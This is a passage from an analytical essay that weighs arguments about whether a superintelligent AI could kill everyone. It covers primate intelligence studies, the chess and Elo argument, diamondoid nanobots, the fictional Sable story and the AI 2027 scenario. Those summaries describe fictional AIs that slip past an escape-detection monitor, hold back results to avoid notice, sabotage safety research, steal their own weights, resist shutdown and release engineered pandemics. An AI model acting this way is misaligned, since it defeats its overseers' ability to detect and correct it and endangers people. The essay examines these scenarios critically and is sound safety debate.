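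The first is *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011) by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland, who searched the scientific literature on 62 primate species for reports of five kinds of behaviour: inventing new solutions, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. They corrected for how much researchers had studied each species. The five counts were correlated across species, and a single factor accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation. Species that scored highly also tended to have larger brains and to do better in laboratory learning tasks. This is good support for Alexander's claim about primates, though field reports are a rough measure of cleverness.

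The second study supports him less. For *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, from elephants to sparrows. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of grabbing at the food it could see. In the other task, the animal watched someone move food from a hiding place where it had found food before, and had to stop searching there. Species with larger brains did better. Both tasks measure self-control, so the study can't show that many different abilities go together. In later tests, ravens matched chimpanzees on the transparent tube task, though their brains are less than a twentieth of the size. This fits Alexander's further suggestion that the number of neurons may be what matters, since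 birds' neurons are very densely packed.

The pattern among AI models is more relevant than either study. Alexander points out that the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. We also know roughly why. Companies train each generation with more computing power and data and better methods, which improves nearly everything at once. In his comparison with cars, Pinker overlooks that engineers can keep increasing whatever caused the improvement, which makes it safer to extrapolate from GPT-6 to GPT-9 than from clever people to imaginary people with an IQ of 300.

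### From test scores to control

Even if there is a general factor in people, primates and AI models, it describes performance on what the researchers measured, which did not include control over other creatures or the physical world. A correlation among mental tasks can't by itself show that a system with a high score could take over a port or a chemical plant.

Other primates offer a crude test of whether intelligence brings power. According to Reader, Hager and Laland, high general ability evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. Every great ape species apart from ours is now endangered or worse, while baboons raid farms across much of Africa and rhesus macaques thrive in Indian cities. Among non-human primates, ranking near the top in general ability has not brought much security, let alone power over the others. Alexander could fairly reply that the gap in intelligence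 between chimpanzees and macaques is tiny compared with the gap between either and humans, and that humans are what endangers the apes. But his argument would then rest on the human case alone, and human power depended as much on culture and numbers as on intelligence.

Pinker has said that expecting an intelligent tool to develop "an alpha-male lust for domination" is a questionable extrapolation from humans. He and Shermer also discussed whether intelligence brings a desire for power on a podcast in late November (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*). Instrumental convergence gives an AI a motive to seek power without any such lust, but the AI would still have to be able to get the resources it wanted.

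On 23 November Pinker published a much longer reply to Alexander, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He begins by mocking the ending of AI 2027, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, and also moves the argument towards the physical world. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, Pinker thinks we have some protection against an apocalypse because AI relies on chips and electricity that humans supply, while Alexander expects humans to hand over power to the machines.

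For now, an AI that wants to keep running has a strong reason to keep people alive. If it killed everyone tonight, the power stations would start to fail within days because nobody would deliver fuel or repair the lines, and the AI would stop soon afterwards. This dependence doesn't protect us from a person who uses an obedient AI to kill and doesn't care what happens to the computers. It would also end once robots could run the mines, power stations and chip factories without help. Defining intelligence won't tell us when that might happen, because it depends on how industry develops.

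### A thousand times faster

In 2022, Aaronson had tried to avoid the problem of defining superintelligence with a thought experiment. He imagined a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, and in a year it would have a thousand years' worth of Einstein's thoughts. If thousands of copies and simulations of other geniuses were added, most people would agree to call the result superintelligent.

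Pinker objected that Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas, including parts of quantum physics and world politics, where he proposed a world government. Pinker also argued that speed doesn't help much with a search that grows exponentially. If each extra yes-or-no choice in a theory doubles the number of possible theories, then a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson replied that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for ignoring hopeless theories, and would have the extra speed as well. This seems right to me, since real physicists don't search blindly either.

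Pinker's other objection was that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials run at a pace that the world sets, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold "would not speed up science a thousandfold". A standard formula from computing shows how strong this point is. If thinking takes up a fraction *t* of a project and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *t*) + *t*/*s*)

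times faster. For a project that is half thinking and half experiment, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the whole thing about twice as fast. Even if thinking takes 90% of the time, the project goes only about ten times faster.

The formula assumes that the experiments stay the same, but a clever AI scientist could choose more informative ones, run many side by side, or find that the answer has already been published. Some work also needs hardly any experiment. The Navier–Stokes problem is mathematical, so an AI can check its own reasoning without physical tests, and an AI attacking software can often find out within seconds whether the attack works. Work in biology and manufacturing usually depends more on slow physical experiments.

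OpenAI published a good example the day after Pinker's long answer appeared. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models helped supply sequences and pick candidates. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, which is how many drugs work. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News.

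The 89% of protein designs that failed had also looked good enough to make. Thinking harder couldn't identify the working designs, at least with current models, so researchers had to make the proteins and test them. Pinker's view predicts this need for testing.

But 11% is also very high compared with chance. In 2001 the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that only about one random protein in a hundred billion would bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The targets are different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but design has clearly replaced an enormous number of experiments with a few. If each design independently has an 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. An AI that needed experiments like these would need access to a laboratory, but only briefly, because twenty tests are a small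 job.

Binding, though, is tested early and easily. A drug also has to survive in the body, reach the right tissue and not poison the patient, and companies take years to find out whether it does. A weapon meant to kill everyone would raise questions that no one could fully answer in a laboratory, such as how a disease spreads through eight billion people who are frightened and trying to avoid each other. An AI could model this, but could not try it out without revealing itself.

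### Diminishing returns

Even if experiments were no obstacle, each further gain in intelligence might be less useful than the last. The commentator Richard Hanania argued this in early 2023, while warning that he was a novice on AI and that his confidence was "pretty low". In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, he asked whether an AI could bring down the Chinese Communist Party by being clever. In a passage from Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023), he considers how the United States could bring democracy to China. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably have more sensible ideas about this than someone with an IQ of 80, but he doubts that an IQ of 160 adds much, because the problem is too hard for anyone. He thinks the same is true of predicting the size of the world economy in 2250.

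The IQ figures are less informative than they look because an IQ score only ranks a person among other people. A score of 160 means roughly the top one in 30,000, but it doesn't measure how the gap in ability between 120 and 160 compares with the gap between 80 and 120, and it can't be used to rank a machine. Hanania later suggested, when introducing an email discussion with Pinker, that people may be primed by arguments over *g* to imagine a single linear scale across species and machines, though his own example also depends on that scale.

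Still, his main point holds without the numbers. On some problems, extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain level. A genius can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and nobody can forecast the economy of 2250, because it depends on too many events that haven't happened. Mathematics seems different. AI has solved problems that the best humans had failed to solve for decades, so the returns to intelligence there evidently don't run out at the human level.

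Diminishing returns mean that an AI's power to harm people levels off as its intelligence grows. This makes us safe from extinction only if that power levels off below what is needed to kill everyone. Hanania's examples of politics and forecasting don't show that it does, because killing everyone might require neither.

Many of Hanania's readers argued that an AI would not have to work its way up through normal politics if it could just find a way to kill us all. He grouped their replies under the heading "Killing is Easier than Control" and called them the most important comments he had received. The argument is sensible as a general rule, because a house takes months to build and an hour to burn down. But an AI that depends on human-run power stations would lose the workers who keep it running if it killed people early. If it waits until machines can replace them, it needs a good deal of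 influence over what people build in the meantime, which Hanania thinks is hard to get.

An AI could gain power by being useful. Companies and governments might use it to automate their factories and electrical grids because doing so is profitable, without anyone being tricked or outwitted. Its power would then come mostly from human decisions, and it might not need to be especially intelligent.

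### Could a superintelligence be weak?

A version of this dispute in 2026 concerned whether a superintelligence might be weak, meaning far better than people at thinking but unable to overpower them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who served in the Trump administration, is the best-known critic of the assumption that it could overpower them. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he recalls that GPT-2 failed at simple classification tasks he tried for policy research, and that by 2023 models did them easily. He therefore accepts most of what Alexander says about the GPT models, but he is irritated by the habit of arguing that a superintelligence could of course do some astonishing thing because it is a superintelligence.

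Ball is right that anyone who says a superintelligence could build a factory in a week, or talk a general into a war, is making a separate claim that needs its own evidence, because the definition of superintelligence covers only mental tasks. He thinks extinction is highly unlikely but not impossible, and he accepts that AI poses catastrophic risks.

His critics reply that an AI doesn't have to be omnipotent to kill us, and might not even have to be superintelligent. People may well give AI systems control of weapons and direct access to biology laboratories. One critic imagined that an AI could then release a new pathogen every week, spread diseases that destroy crops, and finally use drones to kill groups of survivors. Others doubted that control of armies and laboratories would guarantee the death of most people, much less everyone.

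The critics' reply weakens Ball's case for optimism more than the doubters admit, because a weak AI with an army is still extremely dangerous. But the reply also makes intelligence less important to the argument. Anyone who proposes such a campaign still has to explain how each new pathogen would reach people who had already fled from the last one, and who would build and refuel the drones once most factory workers were dead.

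## Yudkowsky and Soares: the chess argument and the story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Nate Soares, its president, believe we can know that a superintelligence would defeat us without knowing how, so they don't think they have to explain who would refuel the drones. They made this case to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title they mean literally. But they have also described two ways it could happen, one involving microscopic machines and the other a fictional AI called Sable.

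### Predicting the winner

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain why they leave the method open. Stockfish is a free chess program that plays far better than any human. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they point out that you can't predict Stockfish's moves unless you play at least as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They expect that as AI gets smarter, its actions will likewise become harder to predict, while it becomes safer to bet that it will get whatever it is aiming for.

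A novice can expect to lose to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves, even though a game of chess consists entirely of moves. If he wrote down the best move he could find for Stockfish at every turn, the result would be a novice's game, which Stockfish could easily lose. But he knows that Stockfish's real moves will be better than his. If Stockfish then plays what looks like a blunder, he should assume that he has missed something and is in more trouble than he thought.

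Chess players can put numbers on this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Someone who has never seen a chessboard could work this out from the two ratings.

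The stronger player doesn't have to be perfect, either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* prompted a discussion of blocked positions that humans can see are drawn but programs misjudge. Stockfish still easily beats everyone, so the objection that a superintelligence would make mistakes is weak.

### What a rating depends on

The prediction is reliable in chess because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, they start with equal forces, and there is a huge record of past games. A conflict with AI differs on all four points.

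The record matters most, since a rating only summarizes it. No AI has fought humanity, so nobody knows *d*, and we can't work it out from test scores in mathematics or programming. Someone who says that we would be like a beginner facing Stockfish is guessing that *d* is enormous. That may be a good guess, but it is the only basis for confidence in the argument's conclusion.

The real world lacks the fixed rules of chess, which could help either side. An AI might use a method no human has thought of, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Humans can also do things a chess opponent can't, such as cutting off the electricity. A chess program's goal is also limited to the game. MIRI uses Stockfish as a model of relentless pursuit, since it never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plan as soon as something gets in the way. *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that many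 different goals would look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal chess moves, but few would in the real world. The usual reply is that companies will train the dangerous AI on much more than chess. This is reasonable, but it means that evidence about the AI's goals has to come from that broader training rather than from chess.

Hidden information makes skill count for less in any single contest. The best poker player in the world beats an amateur over thousands of hands, but loses on many evenings. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, emphasize how hard it is to predict the future. An AI that depended on a long plan would have the same difficulty, and might not get a second try if the plan failed. But it could know a great deal about us without our knowing that it was competing with us.

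### Starting without the queen

Chess games nearly always start with equal forces, so it is easy to overlook how much this matters. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, was superhuman only in symmetric games. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 points and the value of one pawn at about 200. We can estimate how AlphaZero would do against a grandmaster rated 2,500 if it started without some of its pieces, using the textbook values of three pawns for a knight, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

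| AlphaZero starts without | Effective lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| A pawn | 800 | 0.99 |
| A knight | 400 | 0.91 |
| A rook | 0 | 0.50 |
| The queen | −800 | 0.01 |

The estimate is crude, because a missing piece matters more between strong players than between weak ones, and programmers can train an engine to cope with a handicap. They have done this with Leela, another leading program, which plays competitively against grandmasters even when it starts without a knight. But training can't make up for every handicap. If Stockfish had only a king and two pawns against a full set, a ten-year-old who knew how to checkmate would win, because nearly any sensible move would be good enough.

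Humans now have most of the pieces. They run the power stations, armies, mines and laboratories, and an AI that wanted to fight them would start with whatever its owners had connected it to. Unlike a chess player, it could acquire more pieces during the game, and companies might hand them over. So the chess argument gets stronger as people give AI control of more things. Its strength at any given time depends on the AI's physical means, which is the fourth of the six links and one of the things the argument was supposed to let us skip.

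A defender can answer that a superintelligence would cheat, for example by bribing the opponent or tampering with the clock. That is true, but Stockfish's rating doesn't measure cheating. Anyone who relies on this answer needs evidence of how well AI can cheat in the real world, which means discussing particular methods after all.

Even if the chess argument were sound, it would not establish extinction. It predicts that the AI gets what it wants, so we would still need to know that what it wants is incompatible with our survival. Also, checkmate corresponds to an AI takeover, and a player can deliver it with most of the loser's pieces still on the board. For extinction, the winner would have to go on to capture all of those pieces, which players almost never do.

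### Microscopic machines

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had already described a method that would kill every human. An AI with an internet connection designs molecules that assemble themselves into a crude factory, and it gets a person who doesn't know they are working for an AI to make the first batch. The factory builds better machines, about the size of bacteria and as strong as diamond. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world on the wind, enter everyone's blood, and kill everyone at the same moment.

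If this worked, it would supply the last three links at once. The machines would reach a remote island as easily as a city, so no one would survive. The AI would also no longer depend on human power stations. Very few scenarios include a way to do either, which is probably why this one has had so much attention.

Yudkowsky calls the diamond-machine scenario a "lower-bound model". He means that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. Mathematicians use the same reasoning when they prove that a maximum is at least ten by producing an example that reaches ten. But the example has to exist, so the diamond machines set a lower bound only if it is possible to build them.

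Yudkowsky thinks that detailed analysis has shown diamond machines to be physically possible. He also says that critics who doubted even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold have been less vocal since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that largely solved the problem. That criticism is fair, but AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. No similar collection exists for diamond machines, because nobody has built such a machine.

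The most thorough reply is titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" appears to be Yudkowsky's own, but the idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed tiny factories that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. In the early 2000s, a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to build one, hoping to have commercial factories by 2030.

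They got stuck on the first step, which was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. To place an atom, a tool has to form a chemical bond with it and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away. The brick tends to come away with the hand. In one of the group's simulations, the better of two tools failed four times out of five, although it succeeded every time in a later one. The tools also tended to stick to one another, which would be a problem in a factory containing billions of them.

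Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. The one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. The probe kept losing its fine tip against such a hard material, and restoring it was slow. The team switched to silicon and did better, but nobody ever placed the carbon atoms. When titotal asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty answered that "we are a long, long, loooong way" from it.

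Other critics objected to different parts of the story. *Contra EY*, posted a week after Yudkowsky's essay, questioned whether an AI could do any of this without trial and error. An older chemical objection, which appears in *grey goo is unlikely*, is that controlling individual atoms during a reaction takes a large, intricate molecule, "something very much like an enzyme". Living cells prove that tiny machines can use enzymes to copy themselves, but a machine made of enzymes is much closer to a germ than to a diamond robot. Anyone proposing a scenario that relied on such a germ would have to explain why it left no survivors, as with any pandemic scenario.

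titotal guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. That guess is for human researchers, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who replied in the comments, thought it missed the point. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He put the chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory at about 50%, with only 5% for one made of diamond, and admitted that these were wild guesses.

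titotal agreed with Kokotajlo that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, and was over 95% confident of it. They disagreed about how soon anyone could build it. titotal argued that an AI using human laboratories would have to work at human speed, and that one using automated laboratories would first need humans to build them, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought a year or two might be enough, but he was picturing superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" and had never assumed that they would work in secret. titotal questioned whether everyone in that nation would keep quiet.

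Kokotajlo may well be right that such a nation could do it, especially since AI now speeds up research far more than it did in 2023. But his reply changes the scenario, because Yudkowsky's AI needed only the internet and one gullible helper. An AI that commands a nation has already taken over part of the world, and nanotechnology can't explain how it did so.

### Sable, link by link

The book's story begins more modestly, and it covers all six links. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises the story chapter by chapter.

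A company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable, which has a humanlike long-term memory and thinks better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on hard math problems. According to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the run comes to over a trillion units of thought. If each were worth one word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them.

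Nobody gives Sable a hostile goal. Its training has rewarded it for acquiring knowledge and using resources efficiently, so it tends to seek more of both, and it works out that it could get more if it escaped.

Galvanic has prepared for this with several safeguards that worked on earlier models. But Sable doesn't reason in English, and overnight its thinking changes so much that an alarm trained to catch thoughts of escape doesn't go off. Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further on its solutions the next day, so it thinks in a way that will strengthen its plans in future versions. It holds back a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, to avoid attracting attention. Galvanic is pleased with the results and releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies of Sable start to coordinate, steal the model, and run one copy where nobody is watching.

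Over the next several months Sable gathers money, human helpers, robots and access to laboratories, and sabotages rival AI projects. It wants to make itself smarter, but doesn't know how to do that without changing its own goals, which is the alignment problem its makers failed to solve.

Then Sable causes a pandemic. The disease seems mild at first but later gives people cancer. Each patient needs a treatment designed for them, which Sable can do, so humanity devotes every available chip to running Sable. Within six months a tenth of the world's population is dead. Robots take over the vacant jobs, and factories make more robots as more people die.

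Three years after its creation, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve it, and quickly becomes a superintelligence. In about a week it develops molecular machines, which make factories that can double as fast as once an hour. Waste heat from its fusion reactors boils the oceans. Anyone who survived that would die when solar collectors destroyed the crops or panels around the sun blocked the light.

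The pandemic is the cleverest part of the story, because it gives Sable a way around its dependence on human workers, which Pinker expects to protect us. Sable kills people slowly, keeps the survivors working and gradually replaces them. A critic can doubt that a disease could be controlled so precisely, or that nobody would trace it to Sable, but the story does explain how an AI could start killing people before it can do without them.

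The pandemic doesn't kill everyone, though. A dwindling population is still helping to run the world when Sable becomes superintelligent, and the technology of the 2022 scenario kills those people. The story spends years of plot getting Sable out of the laboratory, but to kill the last survivors it relies on molecular machines that Sable invents in a week.

Hourly doubling is an extraordinary assumption. One gram of machines that doubled every hour would weigh about 1.2 × 10²¹ kilograms after eighty hours, nearly as much as all the water in the oceans. Some bacteria double every twenty minutes but have never come close to that mass, because they run out of food. Sable's machines would also need an enormous supply of energy. Just heating the oceans to boiling point takes about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, roughly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a century. Solar power couldn't supply that quickly,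 so the story also depends on fusion reactors that far outperform anything humans have built.

### What the story is supposed to prove

Yudkowsky and Soares would not be troubled by objections to particular steps, because in a coda they describe the details as illustrations and present only the ending as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the middle of the story. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence, but they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

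For the third and fourth links the story does this fairly well. It mentions several ways for Sable to steal its own code, several ways to pay for computers and several ways into a laboratory, so blocking one would leave the others. The AI in Context team dropped many of Sable's special abilities when they retold the story in a 40-minute video. In their version it reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, much like current models. They think a scaled-up version of existing technology might be enough. If so, the early part of the story doesn't depend on the exotic features the book gave Sable.

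The ending also describes several ways to die, including heat, hunger and darkness, but all of them require the same self-replicating machinery. If there is a 50% chance that such machinery is possible, their combined probability can't exceed 50%, however many ways there are to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to take the physics seriously, since the book's website describes the ending as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". It is therefore fair to judge the ending more strictly than the bribes and the stolen code.

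### The reviews

The reviewer for the American magazine *The Argument* had never found this part of the case implausible. The review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, stresses that Sable's plan is only one possibility and recommends the book to readers whose main doubt is whether a very intelligent AI could find a way to defeat us. A favourable *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong agrees with the thesis after adding "probably" before "dies". The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, calls the argument urgent but "not well developed".

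The most damaging review is *More Was Possible* by Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself. She argues that the story depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI leaps from below human ability to far above it, an idea the book covers in two sentences in the introduction and never defends. If AI improves gradually, there should be several systems of similar ability, and people should get many chances to catch one misbehaving. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier draft of the review that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff.

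The story gives Collier's objection some support. Sable is not a superintelligence for most of those three years, and it starts the pandemic long before it becomes one. But it goes overnight from a product under test to something that can outwit the company testing it, and it has no equal rival that might expose it. Without those assumptions, Galvanic or a competitor might have caught an earlier, clumsier Sable. The objection therefore applies mainly to the third link.

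In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a similar point using Microsoft. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but it couldn't easily conquer the world either. They expect AI to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about slow progress by comparing AI to baby dragons. If you tried to enslave baby dragons, it wouldn't matter how slowly they grew up, because they would roast you once they were mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that we know nothing about dragons but a good deal about making AI more obedient. Their reply is fair, although obedience in a weak system is poor evidence that a system would obey when it could get away with disobeying.

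A *Book Review* that the newsletter Changing Lanes reposted in 2026 objects to the second link, arguing that the book never shows why a capable AI must want anything at all. The reviewer also added new evidence against his own argument. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would bring the punishment instead, they gave one only 3% of the time. That does look like wanting something, but the models apparently wanted to spare someone from punishment, which is hardly the alien goal that the book predicts.

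### Could anything count against the claim?

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge, which is also in their title, is unfalsifiability. They say a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about the systems that come before them, though they don't expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, which weighs their essay point by point, agrees with them on this. One commenter replied that many of the dangerous behaviours would not appear until AI was very capable, so the theory would predict a lack of evidence today.

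They were writing mostly about the goals of AI, but the complaint applies even better to the question of mechanism. Yudkowsky describes diamond machines, a physicist explains why they probably wouldn't work, and the reply is that a superintelligence would think of something else. The same reply could be given to objections to the pandemic story, or to any later story.

The claim that there is some way for a superintelligence to kill everyone is hard to test, partly because of its form. It is like the claim that there is some way to climb a particular mountain, which one successful climb would prove but no number of failed attempts would disprove. The claim about superintelligence is meaningful and could easily be true, but critics can't refute it by ruling out one route at a time. The opposite claim, that no such route exists, is just as hard to test before a superintelligence arrives, so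 critics who are certain we are safe have the same problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also defend themselves with an analogy to chess. Suppose I guess that Stockfish will sacrifice a knight, and a friend shows me that the sacrifice would fail. I still expect Stockfish to win, because my confidence came from its rating, not my guess. This defence works well when there is a rating. For AI we have only an estimate of how large the gap in ability would be and how much it would matter, so the defence is only as strong as that estimate.

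It is also available only to people who never treated the stories as evidence. The rules of probability don't let anyone count a story's success and ignore its failure. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence could kill everyone soon after escaping. You also think there is a 40% chance that the diamond machines are feasible, and you would go up to 80% if you learned that they were. Your present 50% has to be the average of where you might end up, so

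0.5 = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × *x*,

which gives *x* = 0.3. If you learn that the machines are not feasible, you have to come down to 30%. You can stay at 50% only if good news about the machines wouldn't have raised your estimate either, and in that case there was no reason to offer them as support.

Yudkowsky is entitled to cite AlphaFold 2 as a defeat for people who doubted what intelligence could do. But some of his own predictions have failed, which shows that at least some of what he says can be tested. In 1999, as titotal found, he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. According to Collier, he also once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and it has since spent years there. Collier complains that the conclusion never changed, and she calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

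Yudkowsky and Soares could answer much of this by predicting what AI should be able to do before it reaches superintelligence. Their ending depends on a mind that can invent new kinds of machine in a week, with very few slow experiments. AI already outperforms most scientists at some kinds of reasoning, so they could name a difficult material or molecular device and predict how few experiments a model should need to make it. If models still needed as many experiments as human chemists do, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to lower their estimate, and if the models succeeded, critics such as titotal would have to raise theirs.

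## AI 2027: a dated scenario and the objection from physical limits

In April 2025, five months before the book about Sable came out, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, which predicts the years before superintelligence almost month by month, with figures for computing power, revenue and the speed of research. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone in 2030. They complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", the same words Ng had used about extinction. No other public scenario comes as close to supplying the specifics that critics wanted.

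### One story, two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued with titotal about nanofactories, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario in which he got many things wrong but predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. As Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, *AI 2027*. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who knows about AI hardware. Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

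AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. About 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about how events might unfold) informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on it. Its writers say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They first reached what they call the "race" ending, in which everyone dies, and then wrote a "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

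AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of ten votes on whether a company should keep using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, which leads to human extinction. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control, though AI 2027 stresses that it doesn't recommend everything people do in that ending either.

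### The race ending

The company, a fictional one called OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each thinking thirty times faster than normal. The scenario does include bottlenecks, at least inside the data centre. This workforce makes research only about four times faster, because experiments need computing power and each extra programmer helps less than the last.

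Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. It wants to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, with almost no concern for what people want. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

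The researchers nearly catch Agent-4. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also show that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But none of this is proof, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee votes to carry on.

Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which gains power mainly by being useful. It only has to lobby, give good advice and trade favours. "AI 2027" deliberately leaves out any superhuman talent for hypnotising people, and suggests that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

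In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs well-paid human workers in building factories, and by the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves, and a single successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both.

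By mid-2030 the robot economy has run out of room and humans are in the way. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, waits until nearly everyone has caught them, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the rest, including sailors in submarines and people in bunkers.

Including its explanatory boxes, the text divides roughly like this:

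| Period | Main events | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to October 2027 | AI takes over AI research; researchers come to suspect Agent-4 | 72% |
| Rest of 2027 | Agent-5 wins the government's trust | 13% |
| 2028 | Military build-up and robot factories | 7% |
| 2029 | The treaty | 2% |
| 2030 onwards | Everyone dies; AI expands into space | 2% |

The introduction makes up the remainder. AI 2027 describes the killing in two sentences totaling 57 words, 15 of them about the last survivors. Most of the text is therefore about the first three of the six links to extinction. The fourth, physical means, takes up a page or two, and there is almost nothing on the last two.

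### Kaveh's objections

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, thinks extinction scenarios give the most detail to the wrong part of the story. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that they devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and then kill everyone in "two or three vague paragraphs". *AI 2027* gives the killing even less space. Kaveh always assumed that machines could outdo the best humans, and wants to know whether, how and why they would then kill nearly everybody.

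Kaveh suspects that people who write these scenarios are extrapolating from hacking a computer to the physical world. A steelworks can't copy itself in seconds at almost no cost, as a program can. Kaveh objects that hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody can duplicate the world's supply chains overnight. Kaveh also argues that a synchronised attack on every continent would be logistically impossible and would carry a serious risk of discovery during the preparations.

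The objection about hauling is easy to test. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks people. Solar panels weigh roughly 10 kilograms per square metre, so covering a tenth of Antarctica, or 1.4 million square kilometres, would take 14 billion tonnes of them, more than all the cargo the world's ships now carry in a year. Three months looks far too short for anything on that scale, even if a robot economy could build its own ships or make panels on site. However, AI 2027 doesn't say how much of the ice Consensus-1 covers.

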